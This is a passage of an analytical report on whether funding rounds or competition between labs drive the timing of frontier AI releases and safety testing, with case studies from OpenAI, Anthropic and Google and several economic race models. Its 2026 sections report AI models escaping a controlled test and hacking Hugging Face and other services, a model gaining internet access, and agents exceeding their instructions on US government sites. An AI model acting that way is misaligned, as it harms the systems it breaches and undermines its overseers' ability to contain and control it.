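Rival launches could also explain some of these dates. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 a week before its February 2026 round and on the same day that OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a week before the March 2025 round and three days before GPT-4.5. The dates alone can't show whether investors, competitors or neither influenced Anthropic's timing.

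Zhang and colleagues have the best figures on how closely rivals' launches follow each other. They counted a model as frontier if it was among the most capable 10% on sale when it was released. Over the 116 weeks ending in May 2026, 30 such models appeared on OpenRouter. Eight were from Anthropic, which had the largest revenue there in 106 of those weeks. The median Anthropic release came one week after a rival's.

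They did not test this against chance, but their numbers allow a rough comparison. The other 22 frontier models came out every 5.3 weeks on average. If Anthropic had launched at random, the median wait since the last rival launch would have been about 3.7 weeks. At least half of its launches came within a week of a rival's, compared with the 17% to 32% expected by chance, depending on how dates are rounded in the weekly data.

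A lab can't build a leading model in a week, so if Anthropic was responding to its rivals, it must have been choosing when to release models that were almost finished. Any time it saved would have come from the final preparations, which can include safety tests. Alternatively, Anthropic may have launched on schedule while rivals hurried to release theirs first, and the study can't distinguish between these cases.

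Eight releases are also a small sample, and rivals' launches may cluster, for example around industry events. If "frontier" means the top 25% of models instead of the top 10%, a new frontier model appeared more than once every two weeks, so almost any launch would have been close to a rival's. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can switch models easily. Its figures leave out ChatGPT and other consumer apps, as well as large companies with their own contracts.

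Those developers give labs a strong reason to keep launching. In Zhang and colleagues' model of demand, a company with just over a quarter of the market would lose about 40% of its share in three months if it stopped releasing models. They also simulated two competing developers that pay a fixed cost for each release, including evaluation and safety work. The simulation contains no funding rounds. When each release cost 0.4% to 0.8% of annual market revenue, each developer released four to six models a year. OpenAI and Anthropic each released five flagship models in 2025.

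The match shows that competition could explain the labs' pace, but the result depends heavily on the assumed cost. With a cost of 4%, each developer released only about one and a half models a year. If cutting safety work makes a release cheaper, competition gives labs a reason to cut it whether or not they are about to raise money.

### Google's pace without funding rounds

Google has no funding rounds to prepare for, but in autumn 2026 it released models faster than either independent lab had in the spring. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks (about one every 12 days).

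Claude Fable 5.2 came out nine days before Neon and ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The timing was an obvious chance to impress potential investors, but Anthropic would have had a good reason to launch a model that month even without a listing.

Over a longer period, the comparison with Google supports the competition explanation less. In 2025 Google released two models that clearly fit the table's definition of a flagship, Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and Gemini 3 Pro in November, while OpenAI and Anthropic released five each. Some of that difference comes from naming, because Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro more than once without changing its number. The four autumn 2026 models were also not all flagships in the same sense. Gemini 4 Carbon, for instance, was at first open only to selected users.

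Google also has investors to satisfy, since Alphabet's shares trade every day and its managers hold many of them, but it doesn't have to sell new shares soon after a weak launch. Its autumn releases show that a developer can release models very quickly without that pressure, but not whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have launched fewer models in 2025 if a parent company had funded them.

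## What do insiders and reporters say moved release dates?

Insiders and reporters have mostly blamed rivals when OpenAI hurried a release. In the four best-documented cases, the people who described the hurry blamed a competitor, and none is known to have blamed a funding round. OpenAI was raising money or had just raised it in three of those cases. All four are from OpenAI, so they reveal little about Anthropic, whose staff have talked more about pressure they expect than about tests they had to skip.

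### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported in February 2023, citing people with knowledge of the company, that its leaders had told staff only about two weeks before the launch to get a chatbot out. OpenAI had been preparing to release GPT-4, a much stronger model, in early 2023. Its leaders feared that another company would release a chatbot first, so staff built one on an older model. The Atlantic later named the rival as Anthropic, which was rumoured to have a chatbot. OpenAI described ChatGPT as a free research preview that would help it learn from users.

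The dates would also fit a fundraising motive. In October 2022 the press reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks with Microsoft, which announced a multibillion-dollar investment on 23 January 2023, 54 days after ChatGPT's launch. But Microsoft already had early access to GPT-4 and was building it into its search engine, Bing, so it could learn little about OpenAI's technology from a chatbot based on an older model. ChatGPT's popularity may have made Microsoft keener to invest, but OpenAI's staff did not expect the chatbot to be such a success.

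### GPT-4o, May 2024

GPT-4o was the first model OpenAI tested under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that members of the safety team had felt pressed to rush the tests to meet a launch date in May. They had about a week, and OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began. A spokeswoman said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

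That September, the Wall Street Journal cited sources who said OpenAI executives wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, which opened on 14 May. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May. Google would not move its conference to give OpenAI more time for testing, so the deadline was fixed in a way that a private funding round's rarely is.

Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned that week. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in the newsletter Obsolete. He was describing OpenAI's priorities over a longer period and did not mention investors. The company's next funding round closed on 2 October, almost five months after the launch, so fundraising is a weak explanation for a deadline measured in days.

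### o3, April 2025

The release of o3 seems to fit best with the claim that funding rounds push labs to release models sooner. OpenAI announced its $40 billion round on 31 March 2025 and released o3, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, on 16 April. Between those dates, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that testers now had only days to examine a new model.

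GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, according to *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week. One of them called the change reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

The testers also had two specific complaints. OpenAI had promised to check how dangerous its models could become if someone retrained them for a harmful purpose, such as making a biological weapon. Such checks require specialised data and outside experts, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done them only for older, weaker models. Testers also often examined a checkpoint, an unfinished version of a model that OpenAI was still changing. A former technical employee called this bad practice because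 customers would receive a version that nobody had tested. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models.

The sources blamed competition from Google, Meta and xAI. Google and Meta have no funding rounds to prepare for, so much of the pressure the testers described came from outside the funding cycle. Google also seems to have been in a hurry. According to Obsolete, it had still not published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April, weeks after releasing the model. The missing report doesn't prove that Google skipped tests, but it suggests that having a rich parent company doesn't guarantee a careful launch.

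Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that it was unfair to say the company had reduced testing. Automation could explain part of the fall from months to days, but not the missing tests on retrained models. OpenAI dropped its promise to run those tests when it revised the Preparedness Framework on 15 April, the day before o3 came out.

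In the new framework, OpenAI also writes that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote critics who saw this as the start of a race to the bottom, although other researchers welcomed the framework's clearer risk categories.

The funding round could not have depended on o3's release, because investors had already agreed on the price and SoftBank's remaining condition concerned OpenAI's restructuring. Investors may have expected a strong model soon after they signed, and OpenAI may have shown them one in private, but no published account mentions either. The comparison with GPT-4 also counts somewhat against a fundraising motive. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, and was still testing it throughout the period when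 it was completing its deal with Microsoft.

### GPT-5.2, December 2025

On 1 December 2025, 13 days after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, telling staff to drop other work and improve ChatGPT. He wrote in a memo that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT", according to a report by The Information relayed by Fortune (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

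Before GPT-5.2 launched, The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release it later in December but moved the date up because of competitors. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* reproduces the passage, which relies on an unnamed source and gives 9 December as the new target. The model came out on 11 December. If the report is right about the original plan, the release came at most 20 days early.

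OpenAI disputed this. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer and business products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that business customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so a working version must have existed before the code red. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), executives also said it would be wrong to see the model as a response to Gemini 3, mainly because OpenAI had been building it for many months. That means the model was not built in a rush, but a company can still move the launch of a nearly finished model by two weeks.

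There is limited evidence that staff wanted more time. Bellan (2025) writes in *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* that some employees "reportedly" asked OpenAI to postpone the release, but she doesn't say who they were or how many. Their stated aim was to improve the model, and nothing in her account suggests that they wanted more safety tests. In *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) report that an employee who worked on ChatGPT described the mood as focused but not panicked.

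On 17 December The Information reported that OpenAI had held preliminary talks with investors at a valuation of about $750 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Mulls Funding at $750 Billion Value, Information Says* (2025) adds that OpenAI had begun talks with Amazon in December about a $10 billion investment. OpenAI might raise as much as $100 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly seeking up to $100 billion in new funding round*. These reports came out six days after the launch and don't give the date the talks began, so OpenAI may have been negotiating with some investors while it was choosing its release date. None of the reports links the talks to the release date.

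Two journalists connected the code red with OpenAI's finances. Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, suggested that Altman feared a less popular ChatGPT could not bring in enough cash for the $1.4 trillion of deals the company had signed. Bellan also thought those commitments might have prompted the code red. Both were interpreting events and cited no insider for this point. The bills they described would fall due over several years and would have worried OpenAI with or without a funding round that winter.

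The code red doesn't look like an attempt to improve the accounts for investors, because it postponed advertising and online shopping, two of the main ways OpenAI hoped to earn more. A company that wanted to show faster revenue growth within weeks would have kept those projects going. Altman may have thought investors cared more about the best model, but his own rule was "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen", and he also had a direct reason to fear Google. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Gemini performed better, "it's basically going to kill OpenAI's API business", meaning its sales to software developers.

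OpenAI had declared earlier code reds over the Chinese lab DeepSeek and over Anthropic's Claude, and Google declared one after ChatGPT appeared.

### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

Researchers mention money more often when they talk about what labs will do in future. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether a lab with a model that could do AI research would sell it to the public or keep it for its own use.

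Financial pressure was the most common argument for a public release, raised in 10 of the 25 interviews, ahead of government intervention with seven. Interviewees argued that labs depend on investors and revenue and therefore can't afford to keep their best product to themselves. The founder of a start-up said labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and so have to manage investors' expectations and show growing revenue.

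But of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half thought that labs would keep such a model internal, and only a fifth thought that they would release it publicly. The others expected it to depend on the company or on government. Interviewees' most common reason for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Limited computing power came up in 10, since chips that serve customers can't run experiments. Many interviewees therefore saw financial pressure as real but not decisive.

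Some interviewees also thought that a lab inside a large technology company could more easily keep a model to itself than one that depends on sales to developers. We would expect this difference if the funding claim were true. The study doesn't give a separate count for this view, but includes it under a broader theme about business models and company culture that came up in six interviews.

These figures aren't a representative poll of the field. The researchers invited 182 people and only 25 (14%) took part, 10 of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. One author sorted the answers into themes, and no one else checked the sorting. The financial pressure theme covers both investors and revenue, and some of the people counted under it were talking about competitors. Most importantly, the interviewees were predicting whether labs would release a model that didn't yet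 exist. They weren't asked whether a funding round had ever changed a launch date or shortened a test.

### What staff and executives said in 2026

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His testimony is useful because Anthropic had filed confidentially for its stock listing in June, so any pressure from investors should have been near its peak when he left.

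Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what would come next, saying "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He said the pressure came from OpenAI and China, and thought Anthropic's fear of both was sometimes excessive. In a WIRED interview described in eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two companies he knew. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argues that the safety work is real but too weak for the pressure on it.

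He had less reason than most to protect the listing. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, which would give him a reason to criticise Anthropic, but he said it had not cut corners. However, he had worked there for only four months, on the early training of models, so he may have seen little of the final tests before a launch.

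Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, came closer to blaming money. Writing in a personal capacity, he said companies keep building systems they consider dangerous because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Commercial pressure could come from investors, customers or both, and Marks didn't link it to any release date. State of AI reported in *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) that Anthropic had not officially replied to Coxon by the following day.

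Another Anthropic safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned in February, the month the company raised $30 billion. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* reports that his letter described pressure to "set aside what matters most", both in society and inside organisations developing AI. He made no specific accusation, so we can't tell from the letter whether he was thinking of the funding round, the launch of Claude Opus 4.6 that month or something else.

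Executives have talked more openly about competition than about investors. Altman told TIME in August that OpenAI "fell behind where we wanted to be" in products and research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) reports his remark alongside annualised revenue, then about $40 billion for OpenAI and more than $65 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing towards self-improving AI was risky and that he favoured voluntary steps and binding rules to slow all the companies down. A rule that bound every lab would remove the fear of being overtaken, but each lab would still have to impress its investors.

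The clearest admission of a financial motive concerns a different kind of product, OpenAI's video app Sora. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that Altman acknowledged OpenAI had launched the app partly to help pay for its enormous costs. Another executive said the app had fewer copyright protections than rights holders expected because this made it more competitive. OpenAI thus gave a commercial reason for weakening a safeguard, but the safeguard protected film studios and artists, and the money was to come from users rather than investors.

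### Models of a race without investors

Economists and computer scientists have built models in which labs neglect safety although nobody is raising money. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, review several earlier ones and report that, under a wide range of assumptions, companies compete by sacrificing safety. Their own model describes what happens to the tests. Suppose a model has passed a danger threshold by a distance d, and the tests have a constant sensitivity r to dangers in that range. The chance that they reveal the problem is:

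1 − e^(−r × d)

If r × d is 2, the tests catch the danger 86% of the time. If a shorter schedule halves their sensitivity, they catch it 63% of the time, and if their sensitivity halves again, they catch it 39% of the time. Bova and colleagues identify competition between labs and uncertainty about how fast AI is improving as the two main causes of such failures. Competition can keep labs from building good tests and from acting on the results.

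*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models research speed instead. Three labs with no investors to satisfy each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Finishing sooner improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. When they race, the labs spend half their computing power on this research and need 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they would take 69 months.

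Gan then calculates that rivalry accounts for more than nine-tenths of a lab's hurry. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points. A lab driven only by impatience and disregard for the losses it imposes on other labs would refuse to wait only if the month lowered the hazard by less than 0.75 points. The rest of the hurry must come from competition for the prize.

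These numbers are an illustration and not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and assumed that labs spend half their computing power on research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until racing labs chose that share. The slow path is also extreme. In the model, a lab that spends a share x of its computing power on capability research takes T months, where:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

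Cutting the share from 50% to 25% delays the finish only from 18 months to about 22, because the lab's supply of chips keeps growing. The lab would have to cut the share to about 0.06% to take 69 months, and no lab is likely to come near that voluntarily. Gan finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule for all labs, because its rivals slow down only partly.

Secrecy can make restraint even harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can agree to go slowly but see each other's progress only after a public release. The longer progress stays hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. Long safety tests before a launch would keep progress hidden for longer unless labs told each other what they were testing.

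*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that labs may take more risks when they fall behind. People in a simplified race game chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind took more risks. Their choices also depended on their opponent's behaviour and how the first round had gone. Their position resembles OpenAI's after Gemini 3, but the researchers found these patterns while exploring the data and had not predicted them. Every version of the game also included a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without one.

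In the models, as in the simulation of competing developers by Zhang and colleagues, rivalry is enough to produce rushed launches and shorter tests. That doesn't rule out added pressure from investors. In Gan's model, labs race because the prize for leading is large, and for a real lab, part of that prize is more money from investors at a better price. A lab that rushes to overtake Google may be doing so partly to get that money, even though its staff would name Google as the cause.

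### How many cases name fundraising as a cause?

The people who spoke to reporters were also likely to know more about rivals than about investors. A tester knows the launch date and can read about Gemini in the news, but is unlikely to attend a meeting with SoftBank. The executives who do attend have good reasons not to say that a funding round cut short a safety test. The sources' silence about fundraising is therefore weaker evidence that it didn't affect release dates than silence from the finance team would be.

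In the published accounts of the four launches, insiders attributed the timing of each one to pressure from rivals, and none cited fundraising as a cause. Reporters also gave a financial reason for GPT-5.2, but it was OpenAI's future bills rather than a funding round.

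## When have labs held models back while they needed money?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held models back while raising money or shortly before they needed to raise it. In the two strongest cases, Anthropic kept the first version of Claude private for most of a year in 2022 and 2023, and OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the same week the press reported that it was seeking $30 billion. But both companies had enough cash to wait, so neither case shows what a lab would do if its money were running out.

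A delay counts against the claim only if the lab gave up something that would have helped it raise money. There are four reasons to doubt that it did:

- Withholding a model can advertise it, because a lab that calls a model too dangerous to release is also telling investors how capable it is.
- The lab may have had other products to sell in the meantime.
- The model may not have been ready, or the lab may have lacked the computing power to serve it.
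- An accident may have left the lab with little choice.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, at least six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it had delayed the release because it chose to use the model for safety research and did not want to speed up progress in AI. It began selling Claude on 14 March 2023, when it thought the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

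Anthropic wasn't short of money when it decided to wait to release Claude. It had raised $580 million in April 2022, most of it from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That November, FTX collapsed, leaving Anthropic's largest backer unable to invest more, and ChatGPT came out the same month. If the need to impress new investors had been decisive, Anthropic would probably have released its own chatbot then, but it waited another three and a half months. Google still invested about $300 million around the end of 2022, before Claude was on general sale, according to the Financial Times.

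The venture firm Spark Capital led the next round, ten weeks after the launch. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* quotes the investor Anjney Midha as saying that more than 20 venture firms had turned Anthropic down. Those refusals seem to date from before the company's first round in 2021, when Claude didn't exist, so the delay in releasing it can't have been the reason. Anthropic's first backers came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many people in it worry about the dangers of AI, and they probably minded the delay less than an ordinary venture fund would have.

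This case stands up well to the four objections. Anthropic had no other product to sell, no accident had forced it to wait, and it said little about Claude publicly before the launch. The evidence that the model was ready comes mostly from Anthropic itself, but Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo had been trying Claude privately for some months before the launch, which suggests that it worked well enough to sell. However, serving a popular chatbot would have taken far more computing power than research did.

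### GPT-4's months of testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It spent about six of those seven months testing the model and changing how it behaved. OpenAI needed money during this time. The Information reported that the company lost about $540 million in 2022, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced an investment that the press put at $10 billion.

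Microsoft already had access to GPT-4, so it did not need a public launch to judge the model. It gave GPT-4 to some of its own customers before that launch, through the Bing chatbot it introduced on 7 February. The case is good evidence that private access can replace a launch as a way for an investor to judge a model. It is weaker evidence of restraint, because OpenAI had not withheld the model from the investor whose money it wanted.

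OpenAI also sold access to older models throughout the wait, and it rushed out ChatGPT partway through. Some of the work on GPT-4 made it more attractive to customers as well as safer. OpenAI reported that the finished model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. A purely commercial company might therefore have spent some of those months the same way.

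### The open-weight model of 2025

On 31 March 2025, the day it announced its $40 billion round, OpenAI promised that in the coming months it would release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It postponed the release twice. On 10 June Altman moved it from June to later in the summer, saying that researchers had made an unexpected advance that would be worth the wait. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he delayed it again for more safety tests, pointing out that OpenAI could not take the model back once it was out. The model appeared on 5 August, about three weeks after the July target.

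Before the release, OpenAI tested the model by retraining it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and published the results. Its own testers had complained that spring that newer models lacked such checks. OpenAI seems to have been more careful with this model than with o3 because it couldn't change or withdraw this one after release.

Investors kept funding OpenAI despite the delay. The New York Times reported at the start of August that OpenAI had raised another $8.3 billion of the $40 billion, ahead of schedule and at the price set in March. But OpenAI lost no direct sales by holding back a free model, and it launched GPT-5, its paid flagship, two days after the free one. The June postponement also had a technical cause, and Altman used the postponement to advertise the research. OpenAI gave up very little by waiting, so the case is a poor test of pressure from investors.

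### Claude Mythos before the $65 billion round

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after raising $30 billion. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic then raised another $65 billion, at more than twice its February valuation, before releasing Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to all customers on 9 June.

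Waiting probably cost Anthropic little by comparison. If a general release had raised revenue by 10%, a two-month delay would have cost the company at most about $0.8 billion at its May run rate.

Anthropic may have gained more than that from the publicity. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay from June 2026, argues that restricting Mythos became a selling point. About 200 organisations in more than 15 countries had access by then. The essay argues more broadly that the market rewards visible restraint, such as refusing to release a model, but cannot reward restraint inside a lab, such as postponing a training run. A weak lab could also call its model too dangerous to release, so in theory the claim alone should convince nobody. Anthropic's claim was easier to believe because outside organisations were using the model and could say if it disappointed them.

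A shortage of computing power may also have contributed to the delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic had acknowledged trouble serving customers, particularly at peak hours, and had since signed new contracts for capacity, including one with Elon Musk's xAI that reportedly costs $1.25 billion a month. Even if Anthropic had thought the more demanding model safe, it might have found it hard to serve it to everyone in April. Customers could buy Opus 4.7 and then Opus 4.8 while they waited.

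So Mythos is weak evidence that Anthropic sacrificed anything. It is much better evidence that investors will pay a record price even if the lab hasn't publicly launched its best model. Anthropic's promise of a Mythos-class model within weeks may have helped persuade them.

Anthropic kept that promise 12 days after making it. Fable 5's filters passed risky requests about biology and hacking to an older, weaker model. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said at the launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" than usual, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have taken longer if it hadn't given a date.

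### A suspension Anthropic did not choose

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide within hours.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces the order to a report that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive took the report to the White House, and at least five other companies also alerted officials. The government classified its evidence. The security expert Katie Moussouris reviewed the public account and thought the model had only done ordinary bug-fixing, which other public models could do. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so at least one investor was willing to help take a flagship model off the market.

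The order could show how much investors care about having the newest model on sale, though it isn't evidence of Anthropic's willingness to wait. Investors' reaction is hard to measure because the $65 billion round had closed two weeks before the order, and Anthropic's next large sale of shares was its November listing. Both models were still unavailable when the essay appeared later in June, but Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 by 9 November. Investors in the listing paid much more per share than those in the May round, but they may have regarded the suspension as over.

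Quarterly revenue is only a rough measure of the commercial damage. Little of Anthropic's existing revenue can have depended on Fable after three days, and total revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters. The suspension may have slowed its growth somewhat, because most customers had to use the unpopular Opus models while the stronger ones were unavailable.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

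OpenAI had more to lose by slowing down in 2026, because Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue and its cash was running down faster than planned. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI was expected to use $45 billion that year, 80% more than it had forecast at the start of the year.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next flagship model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability under the company's safety rules.

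Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

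OpenAI paused while its main competitor, Anthropic, was declining to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said days earlier that it would not have to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to list their shares. A pause by OpenAI alone risked giving Anthropic a lead just as investors were comparing them.

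Still, the August pause is a weak counterexample. An accident, the Hugging Face breach, prompted much of it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, but it had shut down some of its riskiest work immediately afterwards. The wait for customers was also short. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as already launched by 11 September, five weeks after OpenAI had raised the alarm about it. *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the investors from the United Arab Emirates who later led the autumn round did not approach OpenAI until September.

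By the time of the next pause, OpenAI was discussing that round. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI had already learned from the July breach that isolated computing environments alone could not contain such models.

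The public learned of the pause only around 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. If OpenAI's later dates are right, the work had already stopped five days earlier, so the pause probably wasn't for publicity. The White House hadn't demanded it either. President Trump told reporters that week that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

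### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the danger that the model would do things nobody had authorised.

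A day later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion before the new money (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*). OpenAI was trying to persuade investors to improve on their first offer, and it had a new flagship model nearly ready that it could have released if it had believed any new flagship would help.

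This decision is hard to dismiss as advertising. Although the word "persistent" suggests greater ability, few businesses want to give an AI agent access to their systems after its developer has warned that it may go beyond its instructions.

A more plausible objection is that OpenAI was short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because of heavy use of Astra, and The Straits Times reports that it later reduced some limits on that plan. A more persistent model might have used even more capacity. But OpenAI could have limited who used GPT-6.1 and how often, as it was already doing with Astra.

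The incidents of that summer made a release riskier. OpenAI's announcement came the day before AI executives met Trump at the White House, which gave the company a political reason to look careful. Altman had said two weeks earlier that focusing on safety would have a cost but was worth it to keep people's confidence in US developers (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). These pressures may have outweighed pressure from investors, but no single accident involving GPT-6.1 is known to have forced the decision.

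The strongest objection is that OpenAI had plenty of other recent products to show investors, even without GPT-6.1. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old and had sold well. On 29 September the company unveiled Dots, an AI agent that runs continuously, and a new $500 subscription.

OpenAI could also afford to wait. Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, its March round was still worth $87 billion, which would last nearly two years at the 2026 rate if the other investors paid in full. One person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that investors were driving the demand for the new round. OpenAI wanted the money to replace what it would have raised in a listing, which Altman had postponed partly because of safety concerns.

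### Did the pauses hurt OpenAI's round?

The published explanations for the round's poor reception don't mention the pauses. Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*, blames investors' growing doubts about whether AI companies can repay their debts and make a profit. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, reports that investors complained to the Financial Times about OpenAI's use of cash and its opaque accounts. In September OpenAI had told them to expect annualised revenue of $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month before.

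The price doesn't suggest much damage either, because investors ended up paying a slightly higher price than they had offered before the September pause. But they were willing to invest less money in total.

Withholding GPT-6.1 may have had an indirect effect by limiting OpenAI's sales in October. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's run rate had stayed at about $50 billion for two months by the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. People familiar with the figures blamed a weak response to GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model only on 17 November, so it can't explain why revenue had stopped growing in October. Google's rapid launches could also explain the stall, as could the usual decline in interest after a model launch, in this case one in early September.

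In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describe the pause as a competitive disadvantage for the company, according to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The disadvantage they describe comes from competitors, not investors. They argue that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals.

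Even if withholding GPT-6.1 caused the entire cut in OpenAI's valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, the lower price cost existing shareholders little. Assuming the company really was worth $1.4 trillion, they lost about $1.3 billion on the $11 billion it had raised by early November, which is as much cash as OpenAI was using every 11 days. The money OpenAI failed to raise was a much larger problem.

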